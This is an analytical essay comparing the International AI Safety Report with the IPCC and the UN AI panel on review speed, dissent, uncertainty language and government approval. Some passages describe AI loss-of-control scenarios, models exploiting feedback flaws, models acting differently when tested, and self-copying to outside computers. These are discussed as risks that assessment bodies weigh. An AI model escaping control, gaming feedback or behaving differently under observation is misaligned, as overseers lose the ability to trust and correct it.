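Bengio has given his more recent assessments outside the report. When the UN panel released its preliminary report in July, he said, as Xinhua reported, that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. His Security Council speech went further and included policy demands. Both are useful guides to his thinking, but neither replaces a reviewed text from the report's writers, particularly for readers who disagree with his politics.

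### The IPCC's longer cycle

The IPCC's latest complete assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. Its physical science volume could use only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021, and it came out on 9 August that year. The gap of just over six months was about three times as long as the AI report's, and governments used part of it to comment on the summary and approve it.

Between its main assessments, the IPCC publishes special reports on narrower subjects, which are its nearest equivalent to the Key Updates but are slow to produce. Governments asked for a special report on global warming of 1.5°C at the Paris climate conference in December 2015, and the IPCC published it in October 2018. The AI report went from its commission at Bletchley Park to its second full edition in less time. Special reports take so long because they go through expert review, government review and line-by-line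 approval, like a volume of the main assessment. They therefore give readers much the same assurance as a main assessment, whereas a Key Update gives less assurance than a full edition of the AI report.

This pace suits climate science fairly well. Warming trends emerge over decades, so a careful estimate from 2021 is still useful several years later. A similar process for AI would have produced a thoroughly checked report, but few people would still have been using the systems it described.

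### What a shorter interval puts at risk

Publishing quickly and often makes an assessment more relevant to policymakers' decisions and lets its authors correct mistakes sooner. Pouget and colleagues, in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, credited the AI report with accomplishing "a great deal in a short time".

A shorter schedule harms open review first, as the acknowledgements in the Key Updates show. Finding reviewers, waiting for comments and answering them takes weeks, however short the document is. Panel members also have less time to consult specialists at home or draft a formal objection, so a lack of recorded dissent is weaker evidence that they agreed.

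Updating between editions also makes it harder to maintain standards of evidence, because a paper from last month has rarely passed peer review and other researchers have had little chance to repeat the work or find its flaws. The first Key Update acknowledges this problem in its section on biological risks, where many of the studies lacked peer review or independent replication. It is also harder to keep several documents a year consistent, as the two figures for agents' tasks show.

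The AI report could reduce these problems without slowing down. Each update could state its cut-off date, name everyone who reviewed it and describe what the panel saw. Bengio could also revive the chair's note as a dated page on the report's website, listing statements that later events have made out of date, such as the half-hour figure. The page would not need a full review if it only pointed to new evidence and left the reassessment to the next update.

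## How disagreement and uncertainty are reported

The UK government's principles and procedures for the report cover two kinds of disagreement. When researchers disagree about AI, reports should describe the dispute impartially and give the reasons for it. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel may also object to the text itself, for example because they find a draft too gloomy. Their objections go through a series of steps that can end in a printed dissent.

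The hard part of reporting disagreement is explaining why experts disagree. An official who learns only that experts are divided knows to be unsure, but does not know which new evidence to watch for.

### Three views of loss of control

The UK government's 2025 edition describes the probability of loss of control as "particularly contested", so its section on that risk is a good test of the rule. The section reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible in the next several years, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but think it severe enough to deserve attention.

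The dispute is about future AI systems, since the International AI Safety Report also describes a broad consensus that the systems of the time could not escape human control. Experts in the third camp doubt that future systems will escape control but still want governments to prepare for it.

But the passage doesn't give the size of the camps or name anyone in them, and the sentence describing them has no references. "Modest" has no number attached, so it could mean 1% or 20%.

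The rest of the section explains the split better. The writers argue that the risk depends mainly on whether future systems will be able to undermine human control and whether they would do so. They judge that systems are unlikely to gain this ability within several years unless AI progress is extremely rapid, in which case nobody can rule it out. Part of the dispute is therefore about the speed of progress, which an official can follow.

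The report gives evidence on both sides of the second question, and reasonable people could weigh it differently. Training with human feedback has made offensive outputs much rarer, which suggests that developers can shape what their systems do. But there is also some evidence that more capable systems are better at exploiting mistakes in the feedback.

The section ends with a list of missing evidence, including a clearer analysis of which capabilities would be enough for loss of control and more realistic mathematical models. It doesn't connect these gaps to the camps. Knowing what would change each camp's mind would be more useful to a minister than the three labels. For example, the section could report whether a sceptic would change their mind if a model hid its behaviour from its developers outside a laboratory, and whether a worried researcher would relax after five years without such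 a case.

### The 2026 treatment of loss of control and jobs

The 2026 edition describes two groups of experts instead of three. One group considers loss of control implausible, and the other thinks it likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe. Those who simply thought it likely are no longer a separate group, so a researcher who puts the risk at 2% is now grouped with one who puts it at 70%. The description also no longer specifies a time period.

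In other ways the new version is more informative. It cites six sources for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not, so readers can look up who holds each. These counts do not show how many people hold each view. The new version also gives the sceptics' reasons. Some argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. It adds a third source of disagreement, which is how people will deploy AI, including how much access and authority they will give it.

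However, the new version mixes two questions. The section's summary divides experts by how likely they think loss of control is, while the main text divides them by whether they think catastrophic outcomes are plausible. The 2025 edition had pointed out that loss of control need not be catastrophic, giving the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. An expert who expects some AI systems to escape control, but expects humanity to cope, doesn't fit clearly into either group.

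Disagreement about jobs is easier to describe, and the 2026 edition handles it better. It first covers studies that seem to conflict. Research from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell among early-career workers but held steady or grew among older workers. Both findings can be true, since a fall in one small group may barely show in a national total.

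The dispute about the future is more serious. Some economists predict limited effects on total employment. Others argue that wages and employment could fall significantly if AI comes to outperform people at nearly all tasks. The second claim is conditional, so an economist in the first group could accept it but doubt that the condition will be met. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and trace much of the disagreement to differing assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. A labour ministry can monitor both, but the report doesn't give the number of economists on each side.

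The contributors disagree among themselves too. In the 2025 edition they write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and the 2026 edition says that they differ on some points. Neither statement identifies the questions. The report misses an opportunity to poll the contributors anonymously on a few central questions. They are a group of about a hundred experts, many of whom have just read the same draft, so a poll would take little time. The result wouldn't represent the whole field, since the chair and the governments chose the participants, but readers would at least know whose views the figures described.

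### When a panel member objects

The UK government's procedures for disputes within the panel have four steps:

1. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus.
2. If the members still disagree after the panel's meetings, the chair decides.
3. The members receive a near-final version of the text.
4. Any member who still disagrees may have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

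A dissenter can put an objection on the public record but can't block anything, because the chair has already decided by the time this option arises. The procedures don't specify how long an objection may be, who words it or whether the writers may reply. Only panel members can record an objection. A senior adviser who thought the section on jobs was badly wrong could point only to the general disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent any individual's views.

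The published procedures cover only the Interim Report and the 2025 edition. Unless the UK government has adopted new rules without publishing them, panel members for the 2026 edition therefore had no written right to have a dissent printed. Bengio may have offered to print dissents anyway.

Only the Interim Report has a section headed "Differing views". It contains two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. In the first, he objected that the general tone was excessively negative. He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. In the second, he asked for wider coverage of social effects and human rights assessments, and called the lack of material on those assessments a significant omission. He also asked the report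 to cover the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks.

Seoighe objected to how the writers presented the risks and to what they left out, but he didn't dispute a scientific finding in either entry. A panel of government nominees is well placed to notice both kinds of problem. The entries are short third-person summaries, so readers can't tell how much of the wording is his, and no reply accompanies them.

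The first complaint may have had some effect. The 2025 edition includes among its key findings that people's choices will determine the future of AI, and it warns that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism". This is close to Seoighe's concern, but the edition does not link the warning to him.

### What silence can show

The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section for differing views. The procedures also allow dissent in footnotes, but no footnote in the opening pages of either edition records a panel member's objection. Those footnotes define terms, explain the scope or refer readers to the chair's note on o3. Readers could easily miss a dissent in a footnote deep inside a chapter, which is a good reason to put all dissents in an appendix.

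The panel's silence could mean it was satisfied. The writers had much longer to work on the 2025 edition than on the Interim Report, and may have used the comments to resolve most complaints. Seoighe was still on the panel in January 2025 and has no entry in that edition's contents, which fits this explanation.

The lack of a published dissent could have other explanations too. A member might have raised an objection, lost, and decided that a public complaint wasn't worth the trouble. An official might have needed a minister's permission to criticise the text in print, or might not have read the near-final version closely. Since the Interim Report names the objector and the country, a dissent can look like a diplomatic gesture when it is only one person's scientific opinion.

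The absence of printed dissent is therefore weak evidence of agreement. The evidence would be stronger if each edition stated how many members confirmed reading the final draft and how many of those declined to add a differing view.

### The IPCC's calibrated language

IPCC authors also have to describe an unsettled science, and they have a common vocabulary for doing it. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales. One expresses *likelihood*, the probability that something has happened or will happen:

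| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both likely and very likely. The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, and authors with enough information should give a more precise range instead of a term.

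The other scale expresses *confidence* that a finding is valid, in five levels from very low to very high. Confidence is not a probability. For example, a statistician can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

Authors use a grid of two ratings to help them choose a level of confidence. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence increases with either rating. Authors can state a level of confidence or a probability when evidence is robust and agreement is high, but they should report only the two ratings when evidence is limited and agreement is low. They should normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high.

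Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know. They ask for a "traceable account" in each chapter explaining how its authors got from the evidence to their rating.

The guidance also warns that groups of authors tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so it suggests that each author write down a personal estimate before the group talks. It asks teams to decide early which subjects need a range of views and which need a collective judgement.

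The AI report has no such scale in the introduction to either full edition. It uses the same words as the IPCC without defining them. The 2026 summary predicts that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", and a reader can't tell whether that means a probability of 60% or 95%. The UK government's 2025 edition explains that it often avoids confident views because scientists don't yet agree on the risks. That warning is fair, but it applies to the whole edition, so it doesn't help a reader compare one statement with another.

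The IPCC's system has problems in practice. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that authors applied it inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. When Janzwood wrote, the IPCC had not updated the guidance since 2010. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines and found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than the others. The AI report draws on computer scientists, economists, biologists and lawyers, so their familiarity with similar guidance would probably vary too.

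### Three camps and one word

Even writers who apply a likelihood scale correctly can hide a disagreement if they use it in the wrong place. Suppose a panel of 100 experts estimates the probability of some AI disaster and splits into three camps, which put it at 1%, 5% and 70%. These invented numbers roughly match the three views in the 2025 edition: implausible, modest and likely.

The writers want a single term from the IPCC's table, so they take either the average of the 100 estimates or the median, which is the estimate in the middle when they line up all 100 in order. The result depends on the size of the camps:

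| Experts at 1%, 5% and 70% | Average | Term for the average | Median | Term for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30 and 10 | 9% | Very unlikely | 1% | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 40, 30 and 30 | 23% | Unlikely | 5% | Very unlikely |
| 20, 20 and 60 | 43% | About as likely as not | 70% | Likely |

In the second row, the average is 0.4 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.3 × 70%, or about 23%, and the writers would print "unlikely". Of the 100 experts on the panel, 70 think the probability is much lower than that and 30 think it is about three times as high. A minister who reads "unlikely" will probably assume the experts broadly agree that the disaster won't happen, and won't learn that 30 of them expect it.

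The three opinions are the same in every row, so the choice of experts alone moves the average from "very unlikely" to "about as likely as not". That choice matters in a report whose chair picks the writers and senior advisers.

IPCC authors following their guidance would not use a likelihood term here. Agreement is low, and if the evidence were also limited, they would report both and explain the competing views. The AI report's description of camps is therefore closer to good IPCC practice than it first appears. The writers could improve it by adding the missing figures: "Of 100 experts, 40 put the probability at about 1%, 30 at about 5% and 30 at about 70%." This would be no harder to read than the 2025 passage, but someone would have to survey the 100 experts and justify how they were chosen.

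### How readers understand the words

Calibrated language also depends on readers knowing what probability each term stands for, and most don't. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One sentence described more frequent heatwaves as "very likely", which for the IPCC means at least 90%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70%.

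These participants could consult the IPCC's table of terms, as readers of its reports can. A second group saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item about the study, reports that 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's with words alone and 40% with numbers, so most answers were outside the intended range even when the numbers were included.

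Part of the problem is that the IPCC's definitions differ from ordinary usage. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines earlier studies of how people translate such phrases into numbers. On average, people took "very likely" to mean 85% and "very unlikely" to mean 12%, both just outside the IPCC's ranges. They took "unlikely" to mean 20%, well within its range. Budescu recommends moving the boundaries to match how people use the words, removing the overlaps, and always printing a range beside the term.

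Averages also conceal how much individuals differ. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants who received IPCC phrases instead of numbers also interpreted them very differently. The problem is worse with vaguer words. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies have found that people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. The AI report relies heavily on such words, including "possible", "plausible" and "could".

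The wording of a probability can also affect how much readers think scientists agree. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 UK residents imagined a scientist at a round-table discussion who described a rise in temperature as either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Participants took both phrases to mean a probability of about 20%, but 48% of those who read "unlikely" concluded that the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility".

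In another of their experiments, participants inferred more agreement among scientists from "10–33%" than from "unlikely". If the AI report's writers described a risk as unlikely, some readers would suspect a dispute where there was none. This is another reason to state the probability and the level of agreement separately.

Most of this research tested members of the public on statements about the climate. Officials who read assessments for a living may do better, especially if they have specialists to ask. But a minister who has only ten minutes to read a summary would probably do about as well as the people in these experiments.

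### Forecasts and scenarios

The 2026 edition introduced two ways of describing an uncertain future, both in the section on what AI might be able to do by 2030. Bengio wrote in his foreword that they should help policymakers understand the range of potential outcomes.

The forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts and experienced forecasters to put probabilities on future events. One concerns FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. Bengio and colleagues report that experts saw a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030.

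This forecast has a date and a threshold, unlike a statement that mathematical ability "may continue to improve", so anyone can check later whether the experts were too cautious or too bold. A record of such checks would help readers judge how much to trust the next set of forecasts. But the passage gives a single figure for the whole group, without the number of experts or the spread of their answers, so it could hide a split as the invented average of 23% does.

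Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem in another forecast in the same section by reporting the medians of two groups separately, so the reader can see how much they differ. In a pilot study, participants estimated the probability that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among *superforecasters*, generalists skilled at prediction.

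When the participants assumed that AI systems would come to outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, apparently for the superforecasters. This result partly answers the question that the passages on loss of control leave open, because it identifies a piece of evidence that would change people's minds and shows by how much.

The OECD developed the four scenarios, which describe AI in 2030 if progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent rapid pace or accelerates. Each has an explanation of how it could come about and a historical parallel. In the first, for example, AI systems can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they are still unreliable and need a lot of human help. Progress might stall because larger training runs bring diminishing returns, or because investment falls sharply. The parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which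 rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

A scenario is a tool for testing plans. An education ministry could ask whether its training programme for programmers would make sense in each of the four futures, and change the programme if it worked in only one. The ministry can do this without knowing which future is most likely.

A government needs to know how likely each scenario is when it decides how much to spend on preparing for it. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities. Some readers will assume that each has about a 25% chance, and others will choose the one that suits their existing policy. The team could reduce this problem by asking the Forecasting Research Institute's participants how likely they think each scenario is and printing the spread of their answers.

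The sections on loss of control and jobs contain no forecasts of this kind, although experts disagree more about those subjects than about mathematics tests. A probability of human extinction would have limited use because nobody could check it in time to learn from it. Forecasts of earlier warning signs would be more practical. For example, experts could estimate the chance that, by a given date, an AI system will copy itself to an outside computer without permission and keep running there for a week. Sceptics and worried researchers would probably give very different estimates, and within a few years it would be clear whose were more accurate.

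## The absence of government approval

Governments did not have to approve any sentence in the International AI Safety Report before publication, including its forecasts for 2030. Governments nominate the advisory panel, and two ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, but the chair and the writers decide the wording. The IPCC, by contrast, cannot publish a summary for policymakers until government delegates have agreed to every line.

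### What the rules and disclaimers establish

Under the UK government's principles and procedures, publication is the next step after panel members have had a chance to record differing views. Governments do not vote on the text, sign it or meet to endorse it.

The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues had the same arrangement. According to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the other contributors or the governments that supported it.

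The disclaimer that the text need not represent anybody's views lets about a hundred people put their names to a long document without each having to defend every page. An economist who helped with the section on jobs, for example, doesn't need an opinion on virology. The disclaimer gives Bengio responsibility for the whole edition.

The disclaimer also means that even the British government, which owns the text, could reject any finding without going back on anything it had agreed to.

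### Forewords and "backing"

The 2026 edition has forewords by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister of India, which was about to host the next summit. Narayan calls the edition an essential tool for policymakers and commits Britain to strengthening international partnerships and research institutions, but he doesn't endorse or mention any particular finding.

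Vaishnaw comes a little closer to endorsing the content. He describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risks as immature, with significant gaps in the evidence, which is broadly what the 2026 edition concludes. But he also writes that the edition reviews the concentration of power, and a delegate who had gone through the text line by line would probably have noticed that this subject has no section of its own.

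The word "backed" is even vaguer. Bengio's team wrote in October 2025 that the first Key Update had the backing of 30 countries, and journalists have described the full editions in similar terms. The claim goes back to the Bletchley Park summit, which took place before any of the report was written. DSIT, the British technology department, explained in a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah that the 30 nations at the summit had agreed to support the development of a report on frontier AI.

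A government can back the report in this sense without reading it, by agreeing that it should exist, nominating an adviser and letting the organisers print its name. A law firm's blog post, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, uses the word more carefully, describing the edition as backed by the advisory panel.

### How IPCC delegates approve a summary

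When the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve its summary, more than 605 people attended. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), they included representatives of 107 governments, along with people from UN bodies and observer organisations. Approval requires agreement only among the governments that attend, which in this case were a little over half of the IPCC's 195 members.

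The coordinating lead authors, the scientists in charge of each chapter, gave short presentations to help the delegates. The delegates went through the 33-page draft line by line and made many dozens of amendments (Raman, 2014, *IPCC's new mitigation report delivers stark warning for action*). When the full meeting got stuck on a passage, a *contact group*, a small closed-door meeting of delegates and authors, took over.

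The authors have limited power in these meetings. Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, the coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to keep the summary fully consistent with the main report. According to an IPCC fact sheet, their participation ensures that any changes are scientifically robust, but neither document gives them a veto.

The authors have strong grounds for objecting to a false sentence but weak grounds for opposing a deletion. Suppose a draft summary on AI correctly stated that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. If a delegate wanted to change "some" to "no", the authors could point to the chapter that contradicted the change. If the delegate wanted to remove the sentence, the rest of the summary would still be consistent with the chapter, and the authors could only argue that readers needed the information.

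Governments only have to accept the chapters as a whole, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content. According to the IPCC's procedures, the chapters are too long and technical for delegates to change much at a meeting. The cover must state that the working group has accepted the report "but not approved [it] in detail", and the authors must list in writing any changes they make to the chapters to match the approved summary.

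The IPCC also publishes *technical papers*, which governments do not endorse. Experts and governments review the drafts, but the authors complete the text in consultation with the bureau. If a government's objection to the final draft remains unresolved, the paper can include it in a footnote. The procedure for the AI report is very similar. However, a technical paper may only use material from earlier IPCC reports, which governments have already accepted, while the AI report is not based on text that governments have accepted.

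### The Berlin dispute of 2014

The Berlin meeting led to an unusually detailed complaint about approval. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (Stavins, 2014) contains a letter that Stavins sent to the working group's three co-chairs five days after the meeting. Stavins, a Harvard economist, had spent five years as one of the two scientists leading the chapter on international cooperation.

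The authors finished their draft of the matching section of the summary early on the Monday, after months of revising it in response to governments' comments. The delegates reached it at about ten on Friday night. They were unwilling to discuss it in the full meeting, so the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. The group worked from about eleven until after one in the morning, and the full meeting approved the result at about three.

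By then the delegates had removed almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. More than once, they cut a sentence or an example because one or two countries objected, since a single country can hold up the whole process. Several people in the contact group, perhaps most, were also negotiators in the UN climate talks. The section assessed research on the agreements they were negotiating, and Stavins called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". He blamed the procedure for this, not the delegates, who were doing their jobs. Rich and poor countries had behaved in much the same way.

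Stavins had a personal interest, because the delegates had cut his text, and he warned that the chapter's other leader might not share his views. But the co-chairs he was writing to called his questions relevant and important in their reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014). The Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) also confirms that parts of the summary were removed because governments could not agree on them. One of the co-chairs and several leading authors later discussed the deleted material in the journal *Science*.

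Stavins stressed that the governments had not changed the 15 chapters, so anyone could still read the full assessment of international cooperation. But the chapters had more than 2,000 pages, about 60 for every page of the summary, and few ministers would have looked there for the missing material.

A summary about AI would also contain statements that some governments would want removed. The 2026 edition, for example, reports that groups associated with states use AI in cyberattacks. A delegate from one of those states would have a strong reason to object to that sentence, and under the IPCC's rules one determined delegation could get it removed.

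### Whether approval binds governments or weakens findings

The main argument for approval is that governments find it hard to dismiss words they have agreed to. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, write that approving the summaries makes member states active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of the content. Pouget and colleagues argue that governments' commitment to IPCC reports helps the findings enter national and international policy. The IPCC also says that line-by-line discussion makes the summary clearer, which is plausible because a delegate who doesn't understand a sentence can say so while its author is in the room.

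In recent assessments, the summaries grew by 17% to 53% during government review and approval, so the shortening of Stavins's section was probably unusual. Longer summaries aren't always better, though, because delegates can weaken a finding by adding qualifications.

There is some evidence that government approval weakens IPCC summaries. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, among others, weakened the message of a summary in 2023. That article relies on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only media outlet allowed to observe the session, so outsiders have few ways to check such accounts. Pouget and colleagues also mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

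Governments also influence an IPCC report well before the final session. *Governmental Approval* describes disputes over the outline as struggles to control the report's narrative. Ending line-by-line approval would therefore not remove politics from the IPCC.

Approval also may not bind governments very firmly. The United States took part in the 2023 session and announced less than three years later that it would leave the IPCC. A government can contradict a text it has approved if it is willing to accept some embarrassment.

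But governments sometimes act on reports they never approved. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006. The UN later drew on it. This is an encouraging precedent for the AI report, which also began as a British commission.

### The American refusal of 2026

The United States took part in the 2025 edition but is not on the 2026 edition's list of participating countries. Bengio confirmed in a press interview at the time of publication that the United States had not backed the 2026 edition. It had given feedback on earlier versions but, in the reporter's words, "declined to sign the final version".

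It is unclear what "sign" means here. Neither the published procedures nor the edition's account of its own production mentions a signature, and there appears to be no public document explaining what the team asked governments to do. Most likely, the team asked each government for permission to print its name as a participant, and the United States refused. This would fit the only visible change, the country's absence from the list.

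The other 29 governments each nominated someone to comment on the report and, if that explanation is right, were presumably also content to be named in the finished edition. That still doesn't show that they agreed with the findings.

The United States gave no public reason for its refusal, and the Commerce Department did not respond to the reporter's request for comment. The government may have disliked the content or wanted less to do with international bodies. The timing fits the second explanation. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and it announced its withdrawal from the IPCC. Nine days after the edition came out, the United States voted against the appointment of the UN's AI panel. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quoted an American delegate as saying that the country would "not cede authority over AI to international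 bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

However, none of these decisions concerned the International AI Safety Report. A government that objects to such projects in principle may also object to specific passages.

Whatever the reason for the American refusal, Bengio published the edition in time for the summit in India. American comments may have changed some passages earlier, as any panel member's comments might, but the refusal gave the United States no way to block or alter the text. At an IPCC session, an equally unhappy delegation could have held up the summary until the others gave way.

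The report is meant to give governments a shared understanding of AI, but the United States now has no visible part in it. This is a loss because, according to the United Nations, companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, and those two governments have the most influence over them. Because the United States didn't have to explain itself in a printed dissent, readers also don't know whether it disputed any of the evidence.

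### The UN panel as a third design

Governments have a say over the members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but not over its text. The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires an open call for candidates and sets a three-year term. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply and during their term.

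The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines.

The appointments were still political. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), published by the UN information centre UNRIC, reports that the United States requested a recorded vote and called the new body a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine objected to the Russian member because of his alleged links to a state-owned bank, but the Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone.

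States have no vote on what the members write. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the resolution gives governments no right to approve them. The co-chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, but don't have to act on them. Members also promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

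Oweke recalls that developing countries asked for a limited role in guiding the UN panel's administration and governance, and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The UN panel therefore has no equivalent of the IPCC's plenary. The resolution also doesn't set out how members should prepare a report or settle disagreements, so they have to write their own rules.

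When the Assembly appointed the members, the British representative urged them to agree on such rules and publish them. The advice was good, and it also applies to Britain, whose published procedures for the International AI Safety Report formally cover only the first report.

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting on 3 March. Before publication, its members held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report's disclaimer describes the content as a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. This is a stronger claim of agreement than the one in the International AI Safety Report's disclaimer.

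In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise this consensus as too smooth. They want the UN panel to explain what counts as consensus, how it treats minority opinions and how it chooses its priorities. They also find it unclear whether states can filter the findings. The FAQ largely answers that question, but governments still have indirect influence because they appoint the members and set the date of the annual meeting for which the report must be ready.

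Independence from governments also doesn't guarantee independence from companies and donors. Oweke counts four members of the UN panel whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund support the panel's work, but Tucker and colleagues note that it has not published the amounts they gave or any conditions attached. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed the AI companies it assesses.

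### The Carnegie proposal

Pouget and colleagues had recommended a very different role for the UN in their 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argued that no single body could be fast, technically deep and politically acceptable to most of the world, so they proposed two. The UN would run a broad assessment over a cycle of several years, with member states deeply involved, much as the IPCC does. A separate body would publish a narrower assessment of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control its text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions it covered.

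They valued the UN process partly for its negotiations, because many of the officials who took part would also work on AI policy elsewhere. They accepted that the process would be slow and less independent. They admitted that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, since similar bodies have not had the same success.

One alternative Pouget and colleagues considered was the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. Governments supply it with data, commission its reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text. The General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which adds to their legitimacy. Pouget and colleagues doubted that the arrangement would work as well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee.

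Governments have ended up with only half of the Carnegie plan, the narrow yearly assessment, which still has no permanent home. The UN body also plans to report every year and gives governments no say over its text, so it can't play the political role that Pouget and colleagues had in mind. There are now two largely independent assessments of AI, but no assessment whose wording governments have negotiated.

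The two bodies also share people. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers to the 2026 edition, are members of the UN panel. Pouget and colleagues recommended some overlap because it helps each body use the other's work. But the same blind spot could affect both, so agreement between their reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

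### Speed, independence and political commitment

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints | The bureau, mostly from nominees |
| Who decides the wording | The chair and writers | The 40 members | Governments for the summary, authors for the chapters |
| Time between main reports | About a year | About a year | Six or seven years |
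| What one unhappy government can do | Withhold its name | Vote against the members | Hold up the summary |
| What governments agree to | Supporting the project | Appointing the members | Every line of the summary |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has recently been the fastest of the three. On 21 September 2026 it released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened that summer. It was able to do this partly by publishing an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

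Government approval would slow the International AI Safety Report down, but perhaps by less than the IPCC's example suggests. For a synthesis report, the IPCC normally gives governments at least eight weeks to review a draft, then sends them the revised draft eight weeks before an approval session of up to seven working days. These steps take more than 17 weeks, not counting the time for revisions, whereas the 2026 edition of the AI report came out about nine weeks after its evidence cut-off. But that edition's executive summary is only three pages long, and delegates who wanted to agree could probably approve it in a day or two.

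The more serious problem is that some governments might not want to agree. If the report needed consensus, the United States and China could each block sentences about their own companies, as well as findings that might support rules they opposed. Knowing this, the writers might leave out awkward findings before the delegates saw them. Agreement would have been especially hard to reach with a government that refused even to have its name in the 2026 edition.

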